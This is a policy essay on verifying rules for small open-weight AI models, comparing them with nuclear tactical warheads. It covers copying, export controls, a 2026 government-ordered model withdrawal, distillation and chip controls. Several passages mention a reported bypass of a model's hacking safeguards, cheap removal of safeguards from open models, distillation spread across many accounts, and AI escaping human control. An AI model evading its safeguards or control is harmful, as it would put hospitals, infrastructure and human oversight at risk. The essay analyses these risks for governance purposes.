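Some of the evidence supports leaving small models out of agreements. AISI reports that two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had observed. New dangers of this kind appear first in the most capable models, where governments have only a few developers to watch. MIRI and the AI Futures Project worry most about AI that could improve itself and escape human control, and nothing in the record of small models suggests they are close to doing this.

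The number of copies someone can run also matters. With the 27-billion-parameter model, a cluster at the lower of Aguirre's proposed speed limits could produce as much text as about 350,000 home machines at Tunguz's speed. If a catastrophe required that many copies working together, someone with one computer could not cause it, and a rule for large clusters would cover those who could.

This argument is convincing for loss of control but less so for misuse, because a single successful attack on a hospital or a power company does not require thousands of copies of a model. Small models also improve, so a risk that only frontier models pose today may later come from a model that runs on a gaming computer. If the lag of about a year applied to hacking, small models would match the frontier models of April 2026 in the spring of 2027, though their weakness on long tasks suggests that it will take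 longer.

The value of such a delay depends on the danger. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. In hacking, a one-year lag would leave attackers a year behind defenders, provided the defenders had installed the repairs. Biological defences such as vaccines and stocks of medicine take much longer to build, so a year's warning would help less.

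## Can an agreement control model weights once they have been copied?

Limits on training don't affect models that already exist, so some governments have tried to control the models themselves. This can work while a developer keeps the weights on a few secure servers. Once the developer publishes them, a government can still forbid companies to use the model, but nobody can count the copies or get them back.

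### What an inspector could observe

A rule on model weights could ban publishing, exporting, sharing, keeping or running a model file. Publication is by far the easiest to detect, because the public has to be able to find the file. An inspector could download it and have proof of the violation the same day. But other people could have downloaded it by then, so the rule helps only if the threat of punishment deters developers from publishing. That threat would deter a large company more than an employee who leaked the file anonymously.

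Exported goods usually pass through ports, where customs officers can open crates. A model file can leave over an ordinary internet connection. The 27-billion-parameter model fills 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or 13.5 gigabytes (108 × 10^9 bits) when compressed to 4. A connection of 100 megabits a second carries 10^8 bits a second, so sending the smaller file takes:

108 × 10^9 ÷ 10^8 = 1,080 seconds, or 18 minutes

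The larger file takes 72 minutes. A network operator could see that someone had sent 13.5 gigabytes abroad, but many video games are larger than that, and an encrypted file would look like any other encrypted data.

A transfer within one country is even harder to observe, because one person can hand another the compressed file on a memory card the size of a fingernail, without using a network. To enforce a rule against keeping the file, inspectors would have to examine every storage device they suspected. An unplugged drive uses no power and looks the same whatever it holds. If the owner had encrypted it, the inspectors would also need the password.

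Running a model takes hardware and electricity, which inspectors could try to monitor. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that governments can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then. Home computers are less secret than weapons, but there are far more of them. Willison (2026) runs Qwen3.8 27B on a laptop, and an outsider could not distinguish this from other demanding work such as video editing.

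### Deleting one copy

If a country with 300 nuclear artillery shells dismantles one while inspectors watch, it needs nuclear material and a weapons plant to replace it. A company with 300 copies of the 54-gigabyte file could destroy 299 of them and, after a short delay, do everything it could do before, because it can copy the remaining file back onto its other machines. Destroying copies has a lasting effect only when none are left, and inspectors have no way to know which copy is the last.

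Inspectors who watch a warhead being dismantled don't learn whether the country has hidden others. But a country has to build each warhead separately, so if it dismantles a thousand and hides ten, its arsenal is still much smaller. A company that deletes a thousand copies of a model and hides one has given up almost nothing, because it can copy the hidden one again.

Copies can also multiply quickly. If everyone who had the compressed file passed on one copy every 18 minutes, a single file would become 1,024 in three hours. A popular model can spread faster, because many people can download it from a site at once.

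Deletion still has some value when a company sells access to a model. If the company wipes its servers, customers lose the service. Inspectors can confirm that the service has stopped, but not that the company no longer has the model.

### Weights that stay on the developer's servers

Before release, the developer can know which machines hold the weights, and there may be only a few sites to protect. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitoring it closely. Inspectors could examine its locks, staff access and network connections. They could also compare the developer's list of copies with what they found on the servers.

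The developer could also limit how fast data can leave the building. Scher and Thiergart favour such a limit on connections between groups of chips, mainly to stop distant groups from training a model together. Applied to a whole building, it would also slow down anyone trying to copy the weights over the network. It would still let through the text that a model writes, which takes up much less space than the weights.

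At one megabit a second, and about four bytes per token, a data centre could send out roughly 31,000 tokens a second. That is enough for about 600 users at the speed of Tunguz's home machine. Sending out a model would take much longer:

| Model file | Size | Time to send at 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, compressed | 13.5 gigabytes | 30 hours |
| 27 billion parameters, uncompressed | 54 gigabytes | 5 days |
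| GLM-5.2, 753 billion parameters | 1,510 gigabytes | 140 days |

The security team would have months to notice someone taking the largest file but little more than a day for the smallest. The limit therefore protects small models less well, even before release. It also would not stop an employee from leaving with a portable drive.

Checking an inventory of model copies would not reveal a theft the way a missing warhead does, because copying a file leaves the original in place and every entry on the list still correct. Inspectors would have to look for signs of copying in the access logs, which the developer keeps.

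A government may also want to know that the model it tests is the one the developer uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that would run only code both sides had approved. These could confirm that the two models' weights match without revealing them, though current chips may not withstand tampering by a well-equipped state.

Even perfect security for the weights would not prevent distillation, because it requires only the model's answers. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American frontier models.

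### Recognising a model after someone has changed it

Inspectors could identify an exact copy by its fingerprint, or hash, a short number that a standard program calculates from the contents of a file. In practice, no two different files have the same fingerprint. Renaming a file doesn't change its fingerprint, but changing a single weight does. Inspectors could therefore confirm that a declared file was the approved one. But a file whose fingerprint was not on their list of banned models might still be a slightly altered copy of one.

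Ordinary users alter models all the time. Compressing a model by rounding its weights from 16 bits to 4 gives the file a new fingerprint, although the model still answers most questions in much the same way. Fine-tuning also changes the fingerprint, and two people who fine-tune the same model on different examples end up with different fingerprints. A list of banned fingerprints would therefore catch only unaltered copies.

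A better method is to compare the weights. Light fine-tuning usually changes them only a little, and compressed weights are rounded versions of the originals, so a program can often tell that two files are related. The comparison is less reliable if someone has retrained the model heavily or deliberately rearranged its parameters. It also requires access to the suspect file, which a person breaking the rule is unlikely to provide.

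Inspectors who can only query a model could compare its answers with those of a banned model. This is weaker evidence than comparing weights, because fine-tuning can change the answers and a distilled model may imitate another model's answers without containing any of its weights. Negotiators would have to decide whether a ban on a model also covers models distilled from it.

Harack and colleagues list a registry of models and a system for attesting fingerprints among possible mechanisms. Either could help a company prove that it is running an approved model, but neither would reveal a model that its owner had not registered.

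### The export rule of January 2025

In the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department added model weights to its export controls. The new rule would have required companies to get a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models abroad. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes three groups of countries. Exports to the first were exempt, companies exporting to the second could expect approval, and those exporting to the third, which included China, could expect refusal.

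The rule covered only "non-public model weights", according to the law firm Covington (2025). A developer would apparently have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign partner, but not after publishing them. The exemption makes sense because a licence works only while the holder can still decide who receives the file.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year later, though lawyers often describe it as rescinded. Commerce planned to remove the rule formally by the end of September 2026.

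Since Commerce dropped the rule before the deadline, nobody knows how well officials could have enforced it. They would have depended heavily on companies to apply for licences honestly, because an unlicensed transfer would have looked like any other internet traffic.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The first export control the government did enforce against an AI model was much broader. On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, Commerce ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic could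 not reliably sort its users by nationality and withdrew the models within hours.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the government had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards that kept users from Fable's most dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, considered the bypass much more serious.

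Commerce eased the restrictions on 26 June, letting Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

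This is the clearest evidence that a government can control a model before its weights are released. The government cut off hundreds of millions of people with one letter to one company, and its letter of 30 June allowed them back. This worked because those people could use the model only through Anthropic's servers and had no copies of their own. If Anthropic had published the weights, the first letter could have stopped it from distributing more copies but would not have affected the copies people already had.

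The episode is much less informative about verification. Commerce could confirm the shutdown by trying to use the models. It did not need to find out how many copies of the weights existed or whether anyone had stolen one, and it would not have learned either from the order.

The order also stretched the law, because Commerce had to treat access to the model as an export. Rozenshtein considers the weights the part of a model that export law fits best, but they stay on the company's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on weights alone would therefore have affected Anthropic's foreign employees and not its customers.

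Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this was lawful, because a customer who sends a question sees neither the weights nor the source code. Commerce could answer that customers might distil the model. According to the essay, however, the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The rules also exempt software already in wide circulation, which could make published weights legally as well as practically hard to control.

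China seems to be drawing a different line, between handing over a model and letting someone use it. In October 2026 it published a draft list of controlled technologies that adds 23 in AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would leave some online services outside the controls on large models, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). An agreement between the two countries would first need a common definition of an export.

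After June, the White House drew up a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release, but it covers only closed models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Tech Brew suggests this is probably because anyone can download open weights and remove their safeguards, so a safety review would achieve little. This is a good reason not to rely on tests of the safeguards, but it doesn't justify skipping testing altogether. Officials could test what a model does without safeguards before the developer decides whether to publish its weights.

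### Chinese models inside American companies

By July 2026, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering software developers hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into how American companies use such models.

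Their examples show that downloading a model leaves little trace. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Investigators could trace most AI chips to their owners through sales records, but these models had not been sold, so the committees had to ask the companies.

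The chairmen consider models far harder to trace than equipment. Someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Buyers of those products may never learn where the model came from, so it is uncertain how many companies use Alibaba's models without knowing it.

How long removal would take is also uncertain. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen warned of several years and billions of dollars. In the foreword to their report, however, the chairmen use those figures for earlier cases such as Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace. They write that replacing AI models "can take months of work". DoorDash estimated six months for one model built into a larger system. Removal across the whole economy could still take years, because many companies would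 first have to find out which of their products contained a Chinese model.

All these estimates are for replacing a model in a company's products, which is a smaller task than eliminating every copy. After six months' work, DoorDash's app might no longer depend on the model, but the file could remain in a backup, and anyone else could still download it from a public site. The chairmen's recommendations accordingly focus on where models are used. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in a product. Companies that want government contracts have a reason to obey such rules, and auditors can check their records, but a criminal with a gaming computer has no such incentive or records.

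A developer can't fix downloaded copies of a model the way Anthropic could change Fable's safeguards on its own servers. If someone finds a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone can keep the old one. People can also remove a model's safeguards on purpose. The chairmen estimate that doing this to a leading Chinese open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in computing, and whoever does it can publish the result for others to download.

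## How far does the nuclear case carry over to small AI models?

Negotiators left small warheads out of nuclear treaties, and most drafters of AI agreements would leave out small models. Inspectors would struggle to find either, so it is tempting to expect the two omissions to turn out alike. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A small warhead gives off no signal that inspectors can detect from far away.
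2. Negotiators therefore left small warheads out of treaties.
3. Because of that omission, outsiders still don't know how many Russia has.
4. A small AI model gives off no detectable signal either.
5. Leaving small models out of AI agreements will therefore lead to the same lasting uncertainty.

The argument is mostly right about detection but less convincing about why negotiators left warheads out and what followed. It also leaves out copying, which changes what outsiders would be uncertain about. It draws a general lesson from one case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and reports that some of the scholars themselves warn of this weakness.

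### Radiation, dust and files

Nuclear warheads have a radiation signature that can be detected only at close range. INF inspectors used it to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked similar. The SS-20 carried several warheads and the SS-25 only one, so a neutron detector could tell them apart. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use this example to show that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against an objective standard. They see no comparable way to detect in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

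Nuclear work also leaves physical traces, whereas running an AI model leaves nothing comparable in a room. Baker explains that enriching uranium for weapons scatters distinctive particles, which inspectors can collect by wiping a surface with a cloth. At three suspected sites in Iran, inspectors found particles of processed uranium that the government struggled to explain.

A model file is easier to check than a warhead in one respect, because an inspector can identify an exact copy by its fingerprint, without the information barrier that a warhead needs. But the fingerprint doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a study by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, contrasts AI with the nerve agent sarin. Sarin has no civilian use, so inspectors only have to establish whether it is present,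 whereas AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, because the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

### Political reasons for leaving weapons out

The lack of a signature explains only part of what negotiators left out. The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground tests because of a dispute over inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in the *War on the Rocks* article *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a seismologist. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The decisions of 1991 were also partly political, since the two governments could have exchanged totals without any detectors.

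*Trust but Quantify*, another Alva Myrdal Centre study, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. The score combines features such as the number of inspection methods, how much inspectors may see, and whether a country can refuse an inspection. START scored 58.7 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.8. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, but there were many exceptions, which the study attributes to the politics of the negotiations. The score doesn't measure how hard each weapon is to detect, so it can't show how much of a low score comes from politics and how much from technical difficulty.

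Governments can also make rules about things they can't check instead of leaving them out of agreements. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. The pledges of 1991–92 had none. Negotiators could likewise ban certain small AI models without any means of finding them.

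### Uncertainty without a treaty

An omission from an agreement does not always lead to lasting uncertainty. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests, but outsiders learned to detect them because explosions shake the ground and scientists kept improving the instruments that measure this. An international group of experts also spent two decades developing and testing ways to verify a complete ban. That ban has never entered into force, yet according to Baker, the network of about 300 sensor stations built for it detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

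Small models will likely become harder to detect, because better algorithms and chips let developers train the same model at a smaller site. Their lack of a detectable signal is therefore a better reason for pessimism than their exclusion from agreements, since including them would not make them easier to find.

Much of the uncertainty about tactical warheads comes from missing declarations, which a treaty could have required. But a declared number of model copies would be almost useless, because it could be out of date within minutes.

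Outsiders would also be uncertain about different things. They are unsure how many tactical warheads Russia has and where they are. They can download a published model and test what it can do, but they can't learn who else has it or what those people use it for. They would be as ignorant as they are about a hidden warhead only if the small model were unpublished, because they might not know it existed.

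### The two cases side by side

| Feature | Small nuclear warhead | Small AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Visible signature | Radiation, detectable within metres or tens of metres | None in the file; running it looks like other demanding computer work |
| Copying | Impossible; each warhead needs new material and factory work | Takes minutes and costs almost nothing |
| Number of holders | At most nine governments | An unknown number of companies and individuals |
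| Secrecy of contents | Secret design, which inspectors must not learn | Public if the developer has published the weights, otherwise secret |
| Dependence on a scarce input | Fissile material for every warhead | Advanced chips for most training; a consumer machine to run it |
| Usefulness to the holder | Low for many types in 1991; Russia has valued them more since | Everyday use in business, research and private life |
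| Decay and upkeep | Regular maintenance and replacement parts | The file does not wear out, though newer models overtake it |
| Harm from one undetected item | Could destroy part of a city | Depends on the model and the user; adds little if anyone can download the same model |

Warheads need upkeep, so uncertainty about old ones, such as the portable devices Lebed described, becomes less dangerous with time. A model file saved today will work just as well in twenty years. It may become less useful for hacking as defenders fix the flaws it can exploit, but advice on making a poison would not go out of date in the same way.

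The harm from one undetected item depends on what people already have. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the value of nuclear weapons is binary, because even a single old bomb changes a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This is true of a country's first bomb, but one extra nuclear artillery shell made almost no difference to the United States or the Soviet Union in 1991, which is why they could tolerate so much uncertainty about each other's stocks. One extra copy of a published model also makes almost no difference, but the first copy to leave a developer's servers can matter a great deal if the model is dangerous.

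### Fissile material and unlimited copies

Copying is the more important of the two main differences. Baker describes obtaining weapon-usable uranium or plutonium as the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, and design and assembly as comparatively simple. This is why IAEA inspectors concentrate on the material. Both elements are rare and radioactive, and producing them in weapon-usable form requires special facilities. Every additional warhead needs more of this material.

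Inspectors can therefore tolerate small errors. Some countries, including Yugoslavia and South Korea, reportedly diverted tiny amounts of nuclear material while under inspection, but far less than inspections are designed to detect. A country that hides fifty grams of plutonium can't build a bomb that takes several kilograms, but a person who hides one copy of an AI model has the whole model.

The same difference affects how thorough a search must be. For the most sensitive material at declared sites, the IAEA aims for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion. Suppose that inspectors searching for hidden items did equally well, and found each of 100 with a probability of 90 per cent. On average they would miss ten. That would be a good result for warheads, but with copies of a model the inspectors would have to find all 100, and the chance of that would be:

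0.9^100 ≈ 0.00003, or about 1 in 38,000

To have a 90 per cent chance of finding all 100 copies, inspectors would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each one, even if nobody made another copy during the search.

Critics of the nuclear analogy often focus on fissile material. AI Frontiers' article argues that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that its owners can keep from others, as governments can with plutonium. Advanced chips come closest, but they have spread despite export controls. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, are also sceptical of the analogy but accept that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs that few actors control. Baker adds that high-end chip production is more concentrated than uranium mining and processing. For large training runs, then, chips are a reasonable counterpart to fissile material.

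The nuclear analogy fails once a developer publishes a trained model's weights. Klyman and Piliero think very little can then be done to stop the model from spreading. Hatz reports that even Sastry and colleagues, who developed the case for regulating chips, found no direct nuclear parallel to such a release.

Anyone can send a bomb design over the internet as easily as a small AI model, but the recipient still needs fissile material to build a bomb. A small model needs only a gaming computer to run. If small models ran only on specialised chips, governments could control those chips and let the files circulate. They lack that option because the models run on consumer hardware.

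### Unwanted weapons and useful tools

The other main difference is what holders lose. In 1991 the two governments were largely giving up weapons they valued little, and unverified promises are easiest to keep when the parties would have wanted to do what they promised anyway.

The 1991 pledges depended on a low opinion of tactical weapons that governments have since revised. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are trying to modernise their arsenals, including by fielding "more usable" tactical weapons for regional wars.

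Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* attributes this mainly to most governments deciding that the bomb was not worth it. International rules made a bomb harder to build, but a determined country could still succeed with time and luck. If this is right, the nuclear record is weaker evidence that controls work than it seems, because they rarely had to stop a government that badly wanted a bomb.

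Small models are cheap and useful, so few holders would give them up for the same reason. Companies build them into products, and researchers and hobbyists run them at home. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, considers easy copying good news for the world's poorest regions, which could benefit from AI without paying to develop it. A ban on small models would deprive all these users of the benefits, whether or not anyone else obeyed it.

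The people who hold small AI models are also harder for governments to command. In 1991 two presidents could order the withdrawal of nearly every tactical warhead in the world because their soldiers held them. McNamara notes that governments guard nuclear weapons closely, while private companies lead the development of AI. In 2023, according to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. A president who promised to eliminate a published model would be promising on behalf of people with copies whom the government could not identify.

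Governments might need to ban only a few dangerous small models, rather than all of them. If a safer model did the same work, most companies would lose little by switching. Something similar happened in 1991, when precise conventional weapons could replace nuclear ones in some roles. This argument is fairly strong for companies, which have reputations and contracts to protect. It does not apply to someone who wants a model for help with an attack, because a safe substitute would be useless to them.

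### Lessons that do not need a close match

Some writers reject the nuclear comparison. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, complained that comparing AI with nuclear weapons as a threat to human existence was distorting the debate about regulation. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American research institute, argues that the American and Chinese policy statements of July 2025 both made a "category error" by treating AI as a kind of weapon that governments can count and cap. NIPP sees AI as a general-purpose technology and argues that the real competition is over the industrial inputs. This criticism is much stronger against plans to count small models than against proposals to limit chips, which are an input that inspectors can count.

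Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ. The writers she reviews use nuclear history to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn from failures, and to show that governments have seriously considered radical proposals before. Finding that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't support the argument about small models. That argument predicts the same result in both cases, so it holds only if they are similar in the features that produced the result.

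Baker is the most optimistic of the main writers on verification, within narrow limits. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. For that preparation, engineers would need to develop affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing private data, and governments would need to set up a modest inspection system that they could strengthen later. The IAEA began this way, with research reactors, and gained its stronger powers only in the 1990s.

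Baker's conclusion covers AI that developers train on thousands of specialised chips. He would limit inspections to data centres, which keeps them out of people's homes, and his estimate of their cost assumes that people can't get around the rules with ordinary commercial chips. That assumption fails for small models, which people can run and fine-tune on ordinary hardware. Baker also drew his lessons from treaties, most of which included some verification, rather than from the 1991–92 pledges. The pledges give reason to doubt his hope that weak verification systems grow into strong ones, since more than thirty years later they have not led to a single inspection of a tactical warhead.

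In a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, McNamara asks whether nuclear arms control offers "transferable lessons or false equivalence" and finds some of each. He suggests that governments could track the chips used for training as they track uranium and plutonium. But he warns that AI is much easier to replicate than nuclear weapons, which would seriously strain any effort to prevent its spread. He also recommends a Cold War idea called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, in which one power takes a voluntary first step and keeps trying to persuade others to respond. Bush's speech of September 1991 and Gorbachev's reply fit this pattern well. The method works between governments that can see and answer each other's steps, so it suits limits on large data centres better than limits on model files in private hands.

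Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". He means that AI negotiators can borrow ways of thinking about inspections and secrecy from nuclear arms control, but can't assume that rivals have the same reasons for restraint. Some nuclear agreements relied on each side knowing it could not win a nuclear war. A country that expects a lasting advantage from being first in AI may see no reason to hold back.

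He also describes how attempts to improve verification can be self-defeating. A government that fears inspectors will learn its secrets restricts what they can see. This leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, which opponents of the agreement use to demand deeper inspections. Those demands make the government more afraid of spying. Better AI can speed up this cycle because it lets inspectors infer more from the same data.

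Daley's example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. The cycle would work differently for small models. The contents of a published model are already public, so inspectors would learn nothing new about it by examining a copy. To find the copy, though, they would have to search private computers and would see everything else stored there. Their searches would also usually come too late. Daley says an inspection system that finds a forbidden model only after someone has copied it "provides information, not a warning". For a small model, the time available may be less than an hour.

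### Biological weapons as a closer parallel

Biological weapons may be a better match for small models than nuclear warheads are. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces the difficulty of arms control to two features of a technology: how easily inspectors can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how far it is integrated into the civilian economy and the armed forces. Rules need more monitoring when the uses are harder to tell apart, and that monitoring exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is more integrated.

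Arms control is easier when a technology's military uses are easy to distinguish from its civilian ones and the two are not closely integrated. A missile silo meets both conditions, because it looks like nothing else and has no civilian use. A tactical warhead is harder to find, but inspectors who get close can recognise it, and no civilian business depends on it. Biotechnology does badly on both conditions. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, a tank that can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, often in a factory full of trade secrets. Small models do at least as badly, because the same file can summarise contracts or help with an attack. In a chapter for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI as a whole in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses are hard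 to distinguish and deeply integrated.

Biological weapons are also more like AI models than nuclear weapons are in how easily they can be copied. Someone with a live sample of a bacterium can grow more of it, so destroying most of a stock achieves little if a single vial survives. The comparison is still imperfect, because growing a dangerous organism and turning it into a weapon takes skill and a laboratory, and nobody can send a living sample over the internet.

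Other researchers reach a similar view. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2024) considers nuclear-style governance suitable for AI that is dangerous, expensive to acquire, and reliant on physical assets that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he suggests looking at the rules for genetic engineering. Wan, Tefera and their co-authors compare military AI with biological weapons because developers can build either with civilian equipment and turn peaceful work to military ends. They add that major powers blocked a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001 and now resist binding rules on autonomous weapons.

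The history of biological weapons suggests a different outcome from the nuclear case. Governments left tactical warheads out of their treaties, but they banned biological weapons completely without setting up inspections to enforce the ban. They could likewise forbid the most dangerous small models without being able to find them. Such a ban would give governments a legal basis for punishing any violators they caught, which an agreement that left out small models would not.

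## What could govern small models that a treaty cannot verify?

Even if governments can't find the copies of a small model, they can influence what its developer puts into it and how much damage an attacker can do with it. No available option would recall a dangerous model once its weights were public. The most useful options either take effect before publication or work without anyone knowing who has the model.

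### Excluding small models openly

An agreement could state that it does not cover small models, explain why, and set dates for reviewing its lower limit. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude small-scale computing from their proposal, partly because verification can expose sensitive information and concentrate power. For the reviews, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose regular tests of what models below the limit can do.

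The main advantage is honesty. Each party promises only what the others can check, which prevents accusations that no one can settle. A review date also requires the parties to return to the subject, whereas the strategic nuclear treaties set no date for returning to tactical warheads.

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that a review should look for the "enforcement breaking point", the threshold at which a policy stops working. The search for hidden sites would be the first to stop working.

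Suppose an agreement bans training above 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in the main proposals, and each review lowers the limit so that it still covers the same abilities. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then:

limit after t years = 10^27 ÷ 3^t

After about two years, the limit would be 10^26 FLOP. A site with 10,000 H100s, roughly the smallest that satellite images reliably reveal, could perform that much computation in about 290 days. Each further reduction would cover smaller sites, which inspectors would probably miss. Reviews would also have to be frequent, because if they were three years apart, the limit would end up 27 times too high.

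The drawbacks of this option therefore grow over time. At some review, governments would have to choose between a limit they could enforce and one that still covered dangerous models. Either side could also block a change to the limit, and a country whose companies profited from small models would have a reason to do so.

### Controlling chips and large models

Governments could instead control what developers need to make good small models: advanced chips and larger models to learn from. In their survey, Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, all of which would track chip production, register where chips are, or both. They expect tracking to keep working even if dangerous training needs fewer chips. Secret chip factories would become more practical as the chips needed became simpler, but they would still be easier to find than the data centres that used the chips.

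Controls on large models would work through the companies that sell access to them. A company could check who its customers are, limit how much text each can collect, and look for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar queries. These measures would make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive.

Collecting a large model's answers on this scale would still be hard to spot. Suppose a developer wants a billion tokens of answers within a month and spreads the work over 1,000 accounts. Each account would collect about 33,000 tokens a day, which a programmer using an AI assistant could easily exceed. The company running the large model would have to notice that the accounts belonged together.

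According to The Decoder, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable, and of having access to Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow China to buy. Either Moonshot got around both kinds of control, as he alleges, or it built one of the strongest open-weight models in spite of them. But Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking, so the controls may still have caused some delay.

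Chip controls can also encourage the progress that makes small models more capable. Fortune (2026) reports that Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute", so it had to concentrate on research and efficiency. Developers everywhere want to save on computing, so the controls don't explain all of this progress. But a more efficient training method discovered in response to a chip shortage would help anyone who learned of it, including people training small models.

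These controls would not affect consumer graphics cards or models that people already have. They would delay better small models, but they would also mean identity checks and lost sales for everyone else.

### Parallel pledges

Governments could also make promises without a treaty, as Bush and Gorbachev did in 1991. A government might pledge to keep its companies from publishing any model that passed an agreed test of dangerous hacking or biological ability. McNamara recommends voluntary first steps for AI, but not this one.

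In a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Bidgood and Revill examined when such pledges succeed by comparing the cuts of 1991 with Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing in 1985 and Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969. They advise governments to discuss a pledge privately before announcing it, define its scope clearly, choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, and show publicly that they have carried them out. They also think a rival is more likely to respond if both sides have reached a similar stage in modernising their weapons. They acknowledge that three cases can't establish general rules.

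The Soviet Union's 1985 halt to nuclear testing shows how much timing matters. It lasted 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The United States was in the middle of modernising its nuclear forces, and Reagan told reporters that the Soviet Union had finished its own tests. He saw the Soviet offer as an attempt to stop the Americans from catching up.

| Condition | 1985 test halt (not matched) | 1991 cuts (matched within about a week) | A pledge not to publish dangerous small models |
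|---|---|---|---|
| Private contact first | A letter the day before | A briefing and a telephone call the same day | Easy between governments, harder with every developer |
| Clear scope | All Soviet nuclear tests | Clear for shells, vague for storage | Needs an agreed test of what is dangerous |
| Similar stage of development | No | Yes | No; both countries' AI industries are still expanding |
| Costly and hard to reverse | No; tests could resume at any time | Yes, for dismantled warheads | No; a developer can publish a withheld model at any time |
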